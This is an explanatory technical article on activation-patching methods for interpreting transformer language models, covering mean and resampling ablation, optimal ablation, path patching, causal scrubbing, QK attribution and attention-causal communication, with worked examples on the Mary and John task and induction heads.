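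For resampling, they used the donor "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to". They swapped the source's key and value for one destination at a time, as in the causal definition. They reported that the result matched their expectations, and the strange connections from "When" and " and" disappeared. Resampling had flaws too. Each name now had a connection to itself, because the donor changes what a token reads at its own position, and an unexplained connection led into " gave".

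The comparison favours resampling, but less than it seems to. Both sentences begin with "When", and the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting it, so its keys and values are identical in the two runs and resampling them could have no effect. The connection from "When" to " and" would therefore have disappeared whether or not it was spurious.

### The mean lies closer than a donor

Mean replacement removes information that varies across a reference set of texts and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary Mary and John sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses averages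 over natural text, which would also remove information about what kind of task the model is doing.

A mean is a milder intervention than a donor. Let $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2$ be the average squared distance between an activation and its mean. If the donor's activation $a'$ is an independent draw from the same distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a - a' \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert a' - \mu \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\mu)\cdot(a'-\mu)\big] = 2\sigma^2$$

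The last term is zero because the two deviations are independent and each averages to zero. The root-mean-square distance is therefore $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about 1.41 times the distance to the mean. For instance, source B is always 10 away from its mean of 0. A random donor is equally likely to be 0 or 20 away from the original, so the root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1.

A matched donor is not drawn independently, so the last term no longer disappears. If the donor always supplies the opposite value, B moves by 20, which is twice the distance to the mean. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. For a pair of statements, one true and one false, a neuron's original value is at +1, its value on the other statement is at −1, and the midpoint between them is at 0. The positions of zero, averages and random donors'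 values depend on the data.

In one experiment on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers moved one or two influential neurons along a scale from +1 to −1 and measured each later component's contribution to the model's verdict. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly along the scale. In such cases, a full swap has twice the effect of the midpoint because it moves the activation twice as far. Comparing the effects of different replacement methods therefore requires accounting for how far each one moves the activation.

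### Is the mean just a cheap stand-in?

If the metric is linear in the replaced activation, mean replacement gives the same effect as averaging over many donors, and it takes only one run. For source B, both give −1.0. Language models are not linear, so in general

$$m\big(\mathbb{E}[a']\big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[m(a')\big]$$

Suppose that B is 10 on half of the texts and -10 on the other half, and that later layers use only its absolute value. Replacing B with its value from any donor text leaves the absolute value at 10, so resampling correctly shows no effect. Replacing B with its mean, 0, would change the output, even though the absolute value is the same on every text.

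The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a model by resampling, makes a similar argument. A mean may lie outside the range of activations that the model normally produces, where the model's behaviour is unpredictable. Mean replacement can also hide a component that matters. Suppose parts of a model were randomly switched off during training, and the model learned to use module M3 whenever M2 was off. If M2's average output is zero, replacing M2 with its mean has the same effect as switching it off, so M3 takes over and M2 appears to be irrelevant. Resampling instead gives the model a wrong value from M2, and the model performs worse.

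The opposing view is that the wrong value is itself a problem. In the comments on a post about the robustness of circuit tests, one reader asked whether anyone would want mean replacement except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The reply was that resampling pushes the model towards a particular wrong output, and that both methods take the same compute because both overwrite an activation. The compute is equal only with a single donor, since averaging the metric over many donors takes many runs. Li and Janson call the push towards a wrong output "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of the original information. A spoofed model may process the text as if it were a different one, or receive contradictory signals that it never encountered in training.

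When the experimenter replaces the signal on only one connection, the push from the replacement is part of what the causal definition measures. Using the mean signal approximates that measurement, and a few donors are enough to check the approximation. The case for the mean is stronger when the experimenter replaces most of the network's signals to see what a small circuit can do alone, because contradictory signals then accumulate.

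The paper behind that post, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), shows that the choice of replacement affects such tests. When the researchers replaced everything outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, the circuit reproduced less of the model's behaviour under resampling than under mean replacement. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole heads, but not when they replaced connections. The circuit also did better when the mean was taken over more sentences. The distance calculation partly explains this, because an average over $n$ independent donors typically lies $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ from the original, which falls from $1.41\,\sigma$ with one donor towards $\sigma$ as $n$ grows.

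### Choosing a donor

Since patching finds only what deals with the difference between the two texts, the choice of donor determines what it can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" as its donor. Patching between them finds components that deal with the person, but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country. For the Mary and John sentence, each donor tests something different:

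| Donor | What differs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" | The right name | Its place in the sentence; the fact that a name is repeated |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | The right name and its place | The fact that a name is repeated |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | The place of the right name | The right name itself |
| "When Mary and John …, Anna gave" | Whether a name is repeated | The first two names |
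| "When Anna and Paul …, Lisa gave" | All the names, and whether one is repeated | The grammar; the fact that the answer is a name |
| A random text | Nearly everything | Only what all texts share |

A random donor text hides the least information, but its effects are hard to interpret. It might have a verb where the original has " Mary", so a large effect there could reflect the name, the part of speech or the topic. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to explore what each component does, and a wide range of donors to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

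Matched donors also take work to construct. Li and Janson note that each task needs its own, that the two texts usually have to line up token by token, and that some behaviours may have no suitable match. Because a matched donor depends on the original, it may also reveal some of the information the experimenter meant to remove.

Adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words seems to avoid this work. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word. After corrupting the text either way, they restored parts of the network to their original activations and measured how far this recovered the original answer. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of restoring MLPs was two to five times as large with noise as with swaps.

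On the Mary and John task, with probability as the metric, swaps identified one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, while noise identified no Name Mover Heads and two S-Inhibition Heads. Noise also made a head that detects repeated names look harmful, although that head helps with the task. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under the noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because the model then processes the kind of text it normally handles.

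### Noising and denoising

The causal definition uses noising, which means putting donor activations into the original run to find which activations the model needs to keep its answer. Zhang and Nanda instead used denoising, restoring original activations in a donor run to find which ones are enough to bring the answer back.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between noising, which corrupts a signal, and denoising, which restores one. If an output needs both of two signals (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so only noising finds them. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one brings back the output, so only denoising finds them.

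They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. With random words as the donor, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, since its restored activation already includes the results of everything before it. Successful denoising late in the network can therefore reveal little about how the information got there.

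Denoising is also harder to use on a connection like the one from " Mary", because restoring the value at " Mary" does little if the head is attending to another position in the donor run. *reward-lens* uses noising by default, with the preferred of two answers as the original and the rejected one as the donor.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to separate deletion from spoofing. It replaces the activation with the same constant $a^*$ on every input, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

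$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(u;\,a),\; M(u)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(u)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(u;a)$ is its prediction with $a$ in place of the activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm on average than the optimal constant. The expected loss from a randomly drawn replacement is the average of the losses from using each possible value as a constant, and the optimal constant's loss is no higher than that average. Because the optimal constant also contains no information about the particular input, Li and Janson attribute any harm beyond what it causes to spoofing.

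They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the Mary and John task:

| Method | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median) | Rank correlation with matched donors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling from the same task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched donors | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched donor | 88.9% | 1 |
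| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much harm as the best constant (optimal ablation). The harm from the mean and from resampling differed by a factor of about 1.9, close to the factor of 2 between their squared distances, as expected if the loss grows roughly with the square of the change. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the one from matched donors, and it doesn't need matched texts.

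Optimal constants also had a large advantage for circuits. For each method, Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections and replaced the rest. The loss with optimal constants was 88% lower than with resampling, 62% lower than with means and 32% lower than with matched donors. The theorem guarantees that optimal constants do at least as well as means or resampling for any given circuit. It doesn't cover matched donors, which depend on the input, so the 32% reduction is more informative than the other two.

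They also obtained sharper results for factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they erased the subject of a sentence with either noise or an optimal constant, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at the last position. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no window recovered more than 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

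In optimal ablation, a constant trained on Mary and John sentences can encode anything those sentences have in common, including that a name is repeated. A head that supplies only this fact would then appear to carry nothing, just as it would with an average over the same sentences. The method also requires a separate optimisation for each component, and the result depends on the loss and the texts used in training.

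## Resampling queries, keys and values separately

An experimenter can replace everything a head reads, or only part of it. A head normally computes its queries, keys and values from the same running vectors, but an experimenter can compute each of them from a different text. If $x_Q$, $x_K$ and $x_V$ are the three inputs, the head's output at destination $t$ is

$$o(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A(t,s;\; x_Q, x_K)\; W_O W_V\, x_V(s)$$

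Taking only $x_V$ from the donor measures the information in what a head copies, because the head reads from the same positions as before but copies the donor's content. Taking $x_Q$ or $x_K$ from the donor measures the information in where the head reads, because the head still copies the original content, but from positions that depend partly on the donor.

### One head, two kinds of information

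For example, the original prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and the donor "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is " Mary" in both, but the Name Mover Heads have to copy it from different positions. The S-Inhibition Heads help direct their attention to the right one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads is mostly about position and steers the Name Mover Heads' attention away from either the first name or the second.

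Suppose an idealised Name Mover Head attends only to the first two names, with a weight of 0.9 on the one its query picks out and 0.1 on the other. Copying " Mary" with full weight adds 1 to the logit difference, and copying " John" subtracts 1. On the original text, where the query picks out " Mary", the head adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| Taken from the donor | Head reads mainly from | Name it finds there | Output |
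|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First name | Mary | 0.8 |
| Values | First name | John | −0.8 |
| Queries | Second name | John | −0.8 |
| Queries and values | Second name | Mary | 0.8 |

Replacing the values or the queries alone lowers the output by 1.6, but replacing both does not change it. Anyone who resampled the head's whole output with this donor would conclude that the head carries no information, although its query depends on where the right name is and its values depend on which name is in each position.

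Researchers now often run the two experiments separately. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) changed where single heads in a vision-language model read by recomputing each head's scores for the image tokens from its own query and the donor's keys. The head's values and its scores for text tokens stayed the same. Overwriting the keys would have affected other heads too, because four heads share each set of keys in that model. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) tested queries and copied values separately in eight baseline configurations. In each configuration, both had their largest effect in the same head, which was not necessarily the head with the highest attention weight.

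### Path patching and direct effects

The replacement can be narrower still. A head's input is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so an experimenter can swap one earlier head's contribution to one later head's query:

$$x_Q(t) \;\to\; x_Q(t) - o_g(t) + o'_g(t)$$

Here $g$ is the earlier head and $o'_g(t)$ is its output on the donor. Replacing a signal only along a chosen route is called path patching. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace information backwards from the Name Mover Heads, and it was how they found that the S-Inhibition Heads write into those heads' queries. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

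1. Run the model on both texts and save the activations.
2. Recompute the later head's query with the earlier head's donor output in place of the original one, keeping every other contribution.
3. Run the original text again with this query, and let everything after the later head respond.
4. Compare the metric with its original value.

Ordinary patching overwrites the earlier head's output for every component that reads it, and the resulting change in the metric is that head's total effect. Its direct effect on the output is the change in the metric when only the final sum before the logits receives the donor version, while all later heads and MLPs keep their original inputs. An S-Inhibition Head can have a large total effect and a small direct effect because most of its influence passes through the Name Mover Heads. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish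 a component that acts on another directly from one that acts only through an intermediary.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. They give every route its own copy of the input $x$:

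$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, the original input $x$ is 1 and the donor input is 0. The original output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only $x_1$ to 0 gives 10, so the direct effect of $f_0$ is −2. Setting only $x_3$ to 0 gives 6, so its effect through $f_1$ is −6. Setting both to 0 gives 4, for a total effect of −8. The copies $x_2$ and $x_3$ both enter $f_1$, so if $f_1$ were nonlinear, their separate effects would not generally sum to their joint effect.

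To test a hypothesis about which routes matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the original text to those routes and a donor text to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published a more general test, *Causal scrubbing*, in 2022. In this test, a hypothesis consists of a diagram of the model's computation and a statement of what each important part represents. The experimenter then simultaneously resamples everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is true.

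The method replaces a component's activation with its activation on another text. If the component is not in the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any other text. Otherwise, it must come from a text that agrees with the original on whatever the component supposedly represents. For example, suppose a model takes three numbers as input, and the hypothesis is that one component only records whether the first number is greater than 3. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), that component's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.

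The algorithm works backwards from the output to the input, randomly choosing a permitted replacement for each activation. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform about as well as before. Path patching is the special case without any claims about which values are equivalent, so it needs only one original input and one donor input at a time.

### The induction-head experiment

The Redwood team used causal scrubbing to examine induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Dursley" and later breaks off after "Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". The tokenizer splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", and according to the standard account the mechanism has three steps:

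1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "urs" to the position of the "ley" that follows it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the later "urs" matches the key at "ley", because that key records that "urs" came before.
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the later "urs", and the model predicts "ley".

The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It used position information to compute queries and keys but not values. From the attention patterns, the team identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They tested the account on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to help more than knowing which word usually comes next. They did not select cases where induction gave the right answer.

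Their measure was the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The normal model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on another text while everything else stayed on the original, the loss rose to 0.213. The experiments tried to explain this difference of 0.053. For a scrubbed model with loss $L$, the recovery is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

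A recovery of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the normal one, and 0% means it does no better than when the induction heads run on the wrong text. The team paired each original with a single donor throughout, which made the comparisons less noisy.

They first tested each part of the account alone. If the values depend only on the token at their own position, the first layer's contribution to them can come from the donor. Making this replacement recovered 90%. The same replacement for the queries recovered only 51%, so where the induction heads attended depended on more than the current token.

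For the keys, the hypothesis was stricter. Only the previous-token head should matter, only the token just before the current position should matter to that head, and its attention pattern should not depend on the text. The team used a position mask, a table of zeros and ones, to select which content came from the original. The previous-token head's output became

$$\tilde{o}(t) = A'(t,t-1)\,W_O\,v(t-1) \;+ \sum_{s \neq t-1} A'(t,s)\,W_O\,v'(s)$$

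where primes mark donor values. The head received the original content of the preceding token, and took everything else, including the attention weights, from the donor. This recovered 79%.

All three replacements together gave a loss of about 0.194, recovering 35% of the benefit that the induction heads provide on these tokens. The standard account therefore explained some of that benefit, but not most of it. The team had asked some of the researchers who wrote the original paper on induction heads to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right.

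### Four refinements

The team then loosened the hypothesis to find out what it had left out.

**Other first-layer heads.** Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token or the preceding one, so they change a token's vector in a predictable way. The induction heads could have learned to use the changed vector. The team therefore let all first-layer heads contribute original content from the current token to the queries and values, and from the preceding token to the keys, while still taking the attention weights from the donor. This raised the joint recovery from 35% to 62%.

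A match on two or three tokens is stronger evidence of repetition than a match on one. In the Dursley example, both " D" and "urs" recur. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the joint recovery to 76%. Three tokens was the smallest window that gave nearly all of the gain.

Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier occurrence of the current token. The team stopped masking or resampling these heads and the previous-token head when computing the queries and keys. The joint recovery rose to 91%, but the hypothesis became less specific because the four heads could now use anything in the original text.

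The team next tested a simpler description of the three copy-attending heads, treating them as if they always attended to the current token. They took from the donor only the difference between this approximation and the heads' true output. They used the approximation only for the queries and otherwise returned to the second refinement. The joint recovery was 86%, almost as high as before, even though the hypothesis was much more specific.

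### When the pattern depends on the content

The copy-attending heads caused trouble because the first two refinements combined content from the original text with attention weights from the donor. This assumes that a head's pattern is independent of its values, or at least that any relationship between them doesn't matter. For one source, the average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(t,s)\,v(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(t,s)\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(A(t,s),\,v(s)\big)$$

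If the attention weight and the value come from unrelated texts, their covariance disappears. For the idealised Name Mover Head, this would remove its entire average output, which comes from attending to whichever position holds the right name. Over an equal mix of sentences with " Mary" first and " Mary" second, each position has an average weight of 0.5 and an average value of 0, so their product is 0, although the head's true average output is 0.8.

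The copy-attending heads depended on the same kind of relationship. Suppose " Democratic" occurs twice in a text, and at the second occurrence a head gives each copy a weight of 0.5. In the first layer of this model, both copies have the same value $v$ because values contain no position information. The head's output is therefore $0.5v + 0.5v = v$, the same as if it had attended only to the current token.

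Now take the attention weights from a donor, where the head might give its own position a weight of 0.3. If the mask admits original content only from the current position, the head's output becomes $0.3v$ plus 0.7 of unrelated material. The scrubbed head delivers less than a third of the signal, although the information it needs is still present. The fourth refinement repaired this by splitting the output in two:

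$$o(t) = W_O\,v(t) + \big[o(t) - W_O\,v(t)\big]$$

The first term came from the original and the bracket came from the donor. In the " Democratic" example, the bracket is zero on the original text, so the first term contains the whole signal.

The previous-token head violated the assumption less often. In the word "I’ve", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", at full stops and at the word "to". In a further experiment, the team took the head's attention weights only from positions that were typical or atypical in the same way, which raised recovery for keys from 91% to 94% and joint recovery from 86% to 89%.

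### The recoveries roughly multiply

The team reported a recovery for queries, keys and values separately and for all three together. The product of the three separate figures is close to the joint figure in all five experiments, which the team did not report. The last two columns are calculated from the team's published percentages.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three | 100% minus the three shortfalls |
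|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% | 20% |
| Other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% | 59% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% | 75% |
| Four heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Copies treated as current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% | 85% |

In the first experiment, the shortfalls are 49, 21 and 10 percentage points. Subtracting their sum from 100% predicts a recovery of 20%, while multiplying the separate recoveries, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, predicts 36%. The measured recovery was 35%.

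The effects of the three replacements would multiply if induction needs a good query, key and value, and each replacement spoils its part independently. If the query is good on 51% of occasions, the key on 79% and the value on 90%, all three are good on about 36%. Adding the failure rates would count an occasion twice if both the query and the key fail. The same product would result if each replacement weakened induction by a constant factor everywhere, and the averages cannot distinguish these explanations.

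Only the first experiment clearly separates the two predictions. In the last three, the shortfalls are so small that both predictions come within about a point of the measured value. All five experiments used the same model and text, so they are not independent confirmations.

The pattern did not hold when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues retested the standard account with path patching. Their model had the same design, but they scored all tokens and averaged the absolute change in loss. The recoveries were 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys and 64.1% for values, which multiply to 17%, but the joint recovery was 28.2%. After they let first-layer heads contribute information from the relevant positions, the product was 35% and the joint recovery was 48.6%.

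The choice of metric probably explains part of the difference. One of their texts mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction, so weakening the induction heads improves the prediction. This improvement offsets damage elsewhere in an ordinary average, but counts as another failure of the hypothesis when the metric uses absolute changes.

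The Newport example also helped Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find a behavior missing from the account, which they called parroting. One of the induction heads also seemed to raise the probability of tokens that had already appeared, whether or not the preceding token matched. After the account was extended to allow for longer matches, adding the routes that parroting requires brought the joint recovery to 73.5%.

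Multiplication is therefore not a general law, but the first experiment shows that the separate shortfalls are not shares of a whole. They don't mean that the queries account for 49% of what the standard account missed, the keys for 21% and the values for 10%. It is also unclear how high a recovery a good explanation needs. One developer of causal scrubbing later wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed testing whether explanations are useful for practical tasks.

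### What a fixed pattern leaves out

Many methods avoid these complications by holding the attention pattern fixed, as Information Flow Routes does. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses path patching but deliberately ignores the resulting changes in attention patterns, to focus on how attention outputs affect the prediction. For the idealised Name Mover Head, a fixed-pattern method would detect the names in the values but miss the signal that determines which name the head copies.

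Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe how this limited Anthropic's earlier maps of computation in its Claude models. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned Aunt Sally and ended with the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The map showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

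Their solution, QK attribution, explains the score between two positions without a donor. They use a sparse autoencoder to write the running vector at each position as a sum of features, $x(t) \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$ at the destination and $x(s) \approx \sum_j b_j g_j$ at the source. The score before the softmax is a product of the two sums, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$q(t)\cdot k(s) \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_j\big)$$

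Adding the terms for the constant part and for the autoencoder's error makes the equation exact. The largest terms show what the head was matching. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads tended to attend to names in general and matched more specifically on the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their keys. The values still contained "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead, so the suppressed features had been guiding where the heads attended.

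Another example shows that which head attends can itself carry information. The model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and a different group did when it did not, though both groups read similar features from the word. Replacing the yellow features in these heads' queries with red ones changed the model's answer from yes to no.

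*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between the roles of queries and keys and that of values in an induction head that handles rhyme. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". Its queries and keys matched the vowel sound, while its values copied the line break, as in an ordinary induction head. The paper also describes a head that attended from "Ivory Coast" to "a", partly because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

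The main limitation of QK attribution is that it explains one score at a time. In the earlier three-name example, the weight on " Mary" fell because the score of " John" rose, but the attribution for " Mary" would be the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions, but their method does not automatically pick out the competitors that matter. (When one weight is already close to 1, even a large change in a score may hardly affect it.)

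### Attention-causal communication

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) takes competition into account. When a head attends to a source, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions in the running vectors, without which the head would not have attended there. They call this attention-causal communication. The method needs only one run of the model and no donor text.

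They find the directions by splitting the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ into pairs of vectors, a standard operation called singular value decomposition. The score becomes

$$q(t)\cdot k(s) = \sum_k \big(x(t)\cdot u_k\big)\,\sigma_k\,\big(v_k\cdot x(s)\big)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction that the head reads at the destination, $v_k$ is the matching direction at the source, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pairing. Usually a few terms account for most of the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already used such directions to trace signals between heads on the Mary and John task. Because the running vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, each term can be split into their contributions.

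To include the competing sources, Franco and Crovella replace the softmax with relative attention, a simpler quantity that they define in their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*. A source's relative attention is its score minus the average score of all the other sources. If three sources have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the relative attention of the first is 2. If the score of one of the others rises to 2, the relative attention of the first falls to 1.

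This substitute is linear, so contributions to it add up, but it doesn't always track the true softmax weight. If the two competitors' scores are 2 and −2 instead of both 0, their average is still 0 and the relative attention is still 2, but the softmax weight falls from 0.79 to 0.50.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues replaced the substitute with the real softmax. Their version, ACC++, ranks every combination of an earlier component and a direction by its estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes the combinations one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. On the Mary and John task, this reduced the average number of connections in the traced circuits from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The smaller sets still accounted for the attention under the removal test,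 so explaining it did not require many of the connections in the earlier circuits.

The circuits also differed between sentences. In GPT-2 small they depended strongly on the order of the names, which fits the positional signal from the S-Inhibition Heads. Averaging over both orders could hide this difference.

ACC++ tests signals by removing them, so it can select constants that resampling would ignore. QK attributions also include such constants. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that part of the attention to the correct answer came from a fixed term in the queries. This term favoured correct answers whether or not the text contained a multiple-choice question.

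The directions are also easier to compute than to interpret. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) acknowledge that several studies had assumed without sound justification that such directions correspond to meaningful features. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe the signals that ACC++ found on the Mary and John task, then tested statistically whether each description fitted. 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

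## What is assumed independent when inputs are resampled

In the induction experiment, taking a head's attention weights from one text and its content from another broke the relationship between them, so the copy-attending heads appeared to carry less information than they did. The same problem can arise when any two parts of a computation are resampled from different texts.

Let $a$ and $b$ be two activations, and let $P(a,b)$ be the frequency of each combination across the donor texts. If both replacements come from one donor, the pair follows this joint distribution. If each comes from its own donor, the pair follows the product of the two separate distributions, called marginals:

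$$\text{shared donor: } (a',b') \sim P(a,b) \qquad\qquad \text{separate donors: } (a',b') \sim P(a)\,P(b)$$

Each activation still takes its usual values with their usual frequencies, and only the combinations change. For an output $f(a,b)$, the two averages differ by

$$\sum_{a,b} \big[P(a,b) - P(a)\,P(b)\big]\, f(a,b)$$

The average output is the same whether $a$ and $b$ are drawn from one donor text or from separate ones if $a$ and $b$ are independent in the donor texts. It is also the same if the output is a sum, $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, because the average of a sum depends only on the marginals. In other cases, the result can depend on how many donors the experimenter draws.

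Even patching one activation at a time treats $a$ and $b$ as independent. If $b$ comes from an unrelated donor input while $a$ keeps its original value, the pair again follows $P(a)\,P(b)$ across many original inputs.

### Two heads that always match

Suppose two heads write numbers $x$ and $y$ that are always equal, +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half. A later layer multiplies them, so the output $xy$ is 1 on every text.

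If both heads get their values from one donor, the pair is either (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), so the output stays at 1 and the effect is 0. With separate donors, all four combinations are equally likely. Two of them give an output of −1, so the average output is 0 and the effect is −1.

Each answer has good arguments for it. The shared donor shows what would have happened if the model had read another text, and the output would have been 1 on any other text too. The pair therefore carries no information about the text that changes the output. Every state in this experiment is also one the model normally reaches.

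Resampling the two heads from separate donors shows that the output depends on the heads being equal. Anyone planning to delete or retrain one of them would need to know this, and resampling both from a shared donor doesn't reveal it. But half of the states in the separate-donor experiment never occur in normal use, so the effect of −1 describes a failure that no text would cause.

For the question of how much information a set of heads carries, the shared donor gives the appropriate answer, because a different text would have changed both heads together. Separate donors answer a question about coordination between the heads. Resampling $x$ alone also gives an effect of −1, although neither head can change the output on a real text. (The next section treats such interactions formally.)

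The usual replacement methods split between the two answers:

| Replacement for both heads | Average output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | −1 |
| Means | 0 | −1 |
| Matched donor with the opposite sign | 1 | 0 |
| One random donor for both | 1 | 0 |
| A separate random donor for each | 0 | −1 |
| Gaussian noise with the heads' joint mean and covariance | 1 | 0 |

The Gaussian result is right only on average. Both heads receive the same random number $g$, so the output is $g^2$, which averages 1 but exceeds 4 in about one of every twenty draws. The real output never varies.

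Using separate donors destroys the dependence between the two activations, which is measured by their mutual information. Here it is 1 bit, since either value determines the other. If the later layer added $x$ and $y$ instead of multiplying them, separate donors would still destroy this bit, but the average output would not change.

### Tokens, connections and heads

Language contains many dependencies of this kind, such as those between a token and the words around it. If the original is "She flew to Hong Kong" and the donor is "She flew to Los Angeles", swapping only the last token gives the model "Hong Angeles", which will have been very rare in its training data. Swapping only a later layer's key and value at that position causes a similar mismatch, because a later destination position then receives information about " Hong" from the original and a vector from the donor that probably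 already contains information about "Los". In both cases, the effect combines the loss of " Kong" with the model's response to a broken name. Taking both positions from the same donor avoids this problem.

Changing " store" to " park" in the Mary and John sentence is harmless if the experimenter chose the place independently of the names. Replacing the second " John" with a name from an unrelated donor is less clearly harmless. The resulting sentence is still of a kind common in the model's training data, but the measured effect includes the effect of removing the repeated name.

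The two ends of a connection also depend on each other. The causal definition pairs the original query with a donor's key. This matters little for a head whose query mainly picks out a position, such as a Name Mover Head, because almost any name can appear there. It matters more for a Duplicate Token Head, which detects that a name has occurred before. If the donor has " Felix" in place of the first " John", the names at the two ends no longer match, so the resulting effect is evidence that the head responds to repetition. Testing whether the head also passes on which name is repeated requires a donor with " Felix" in both places, which keeps the match.

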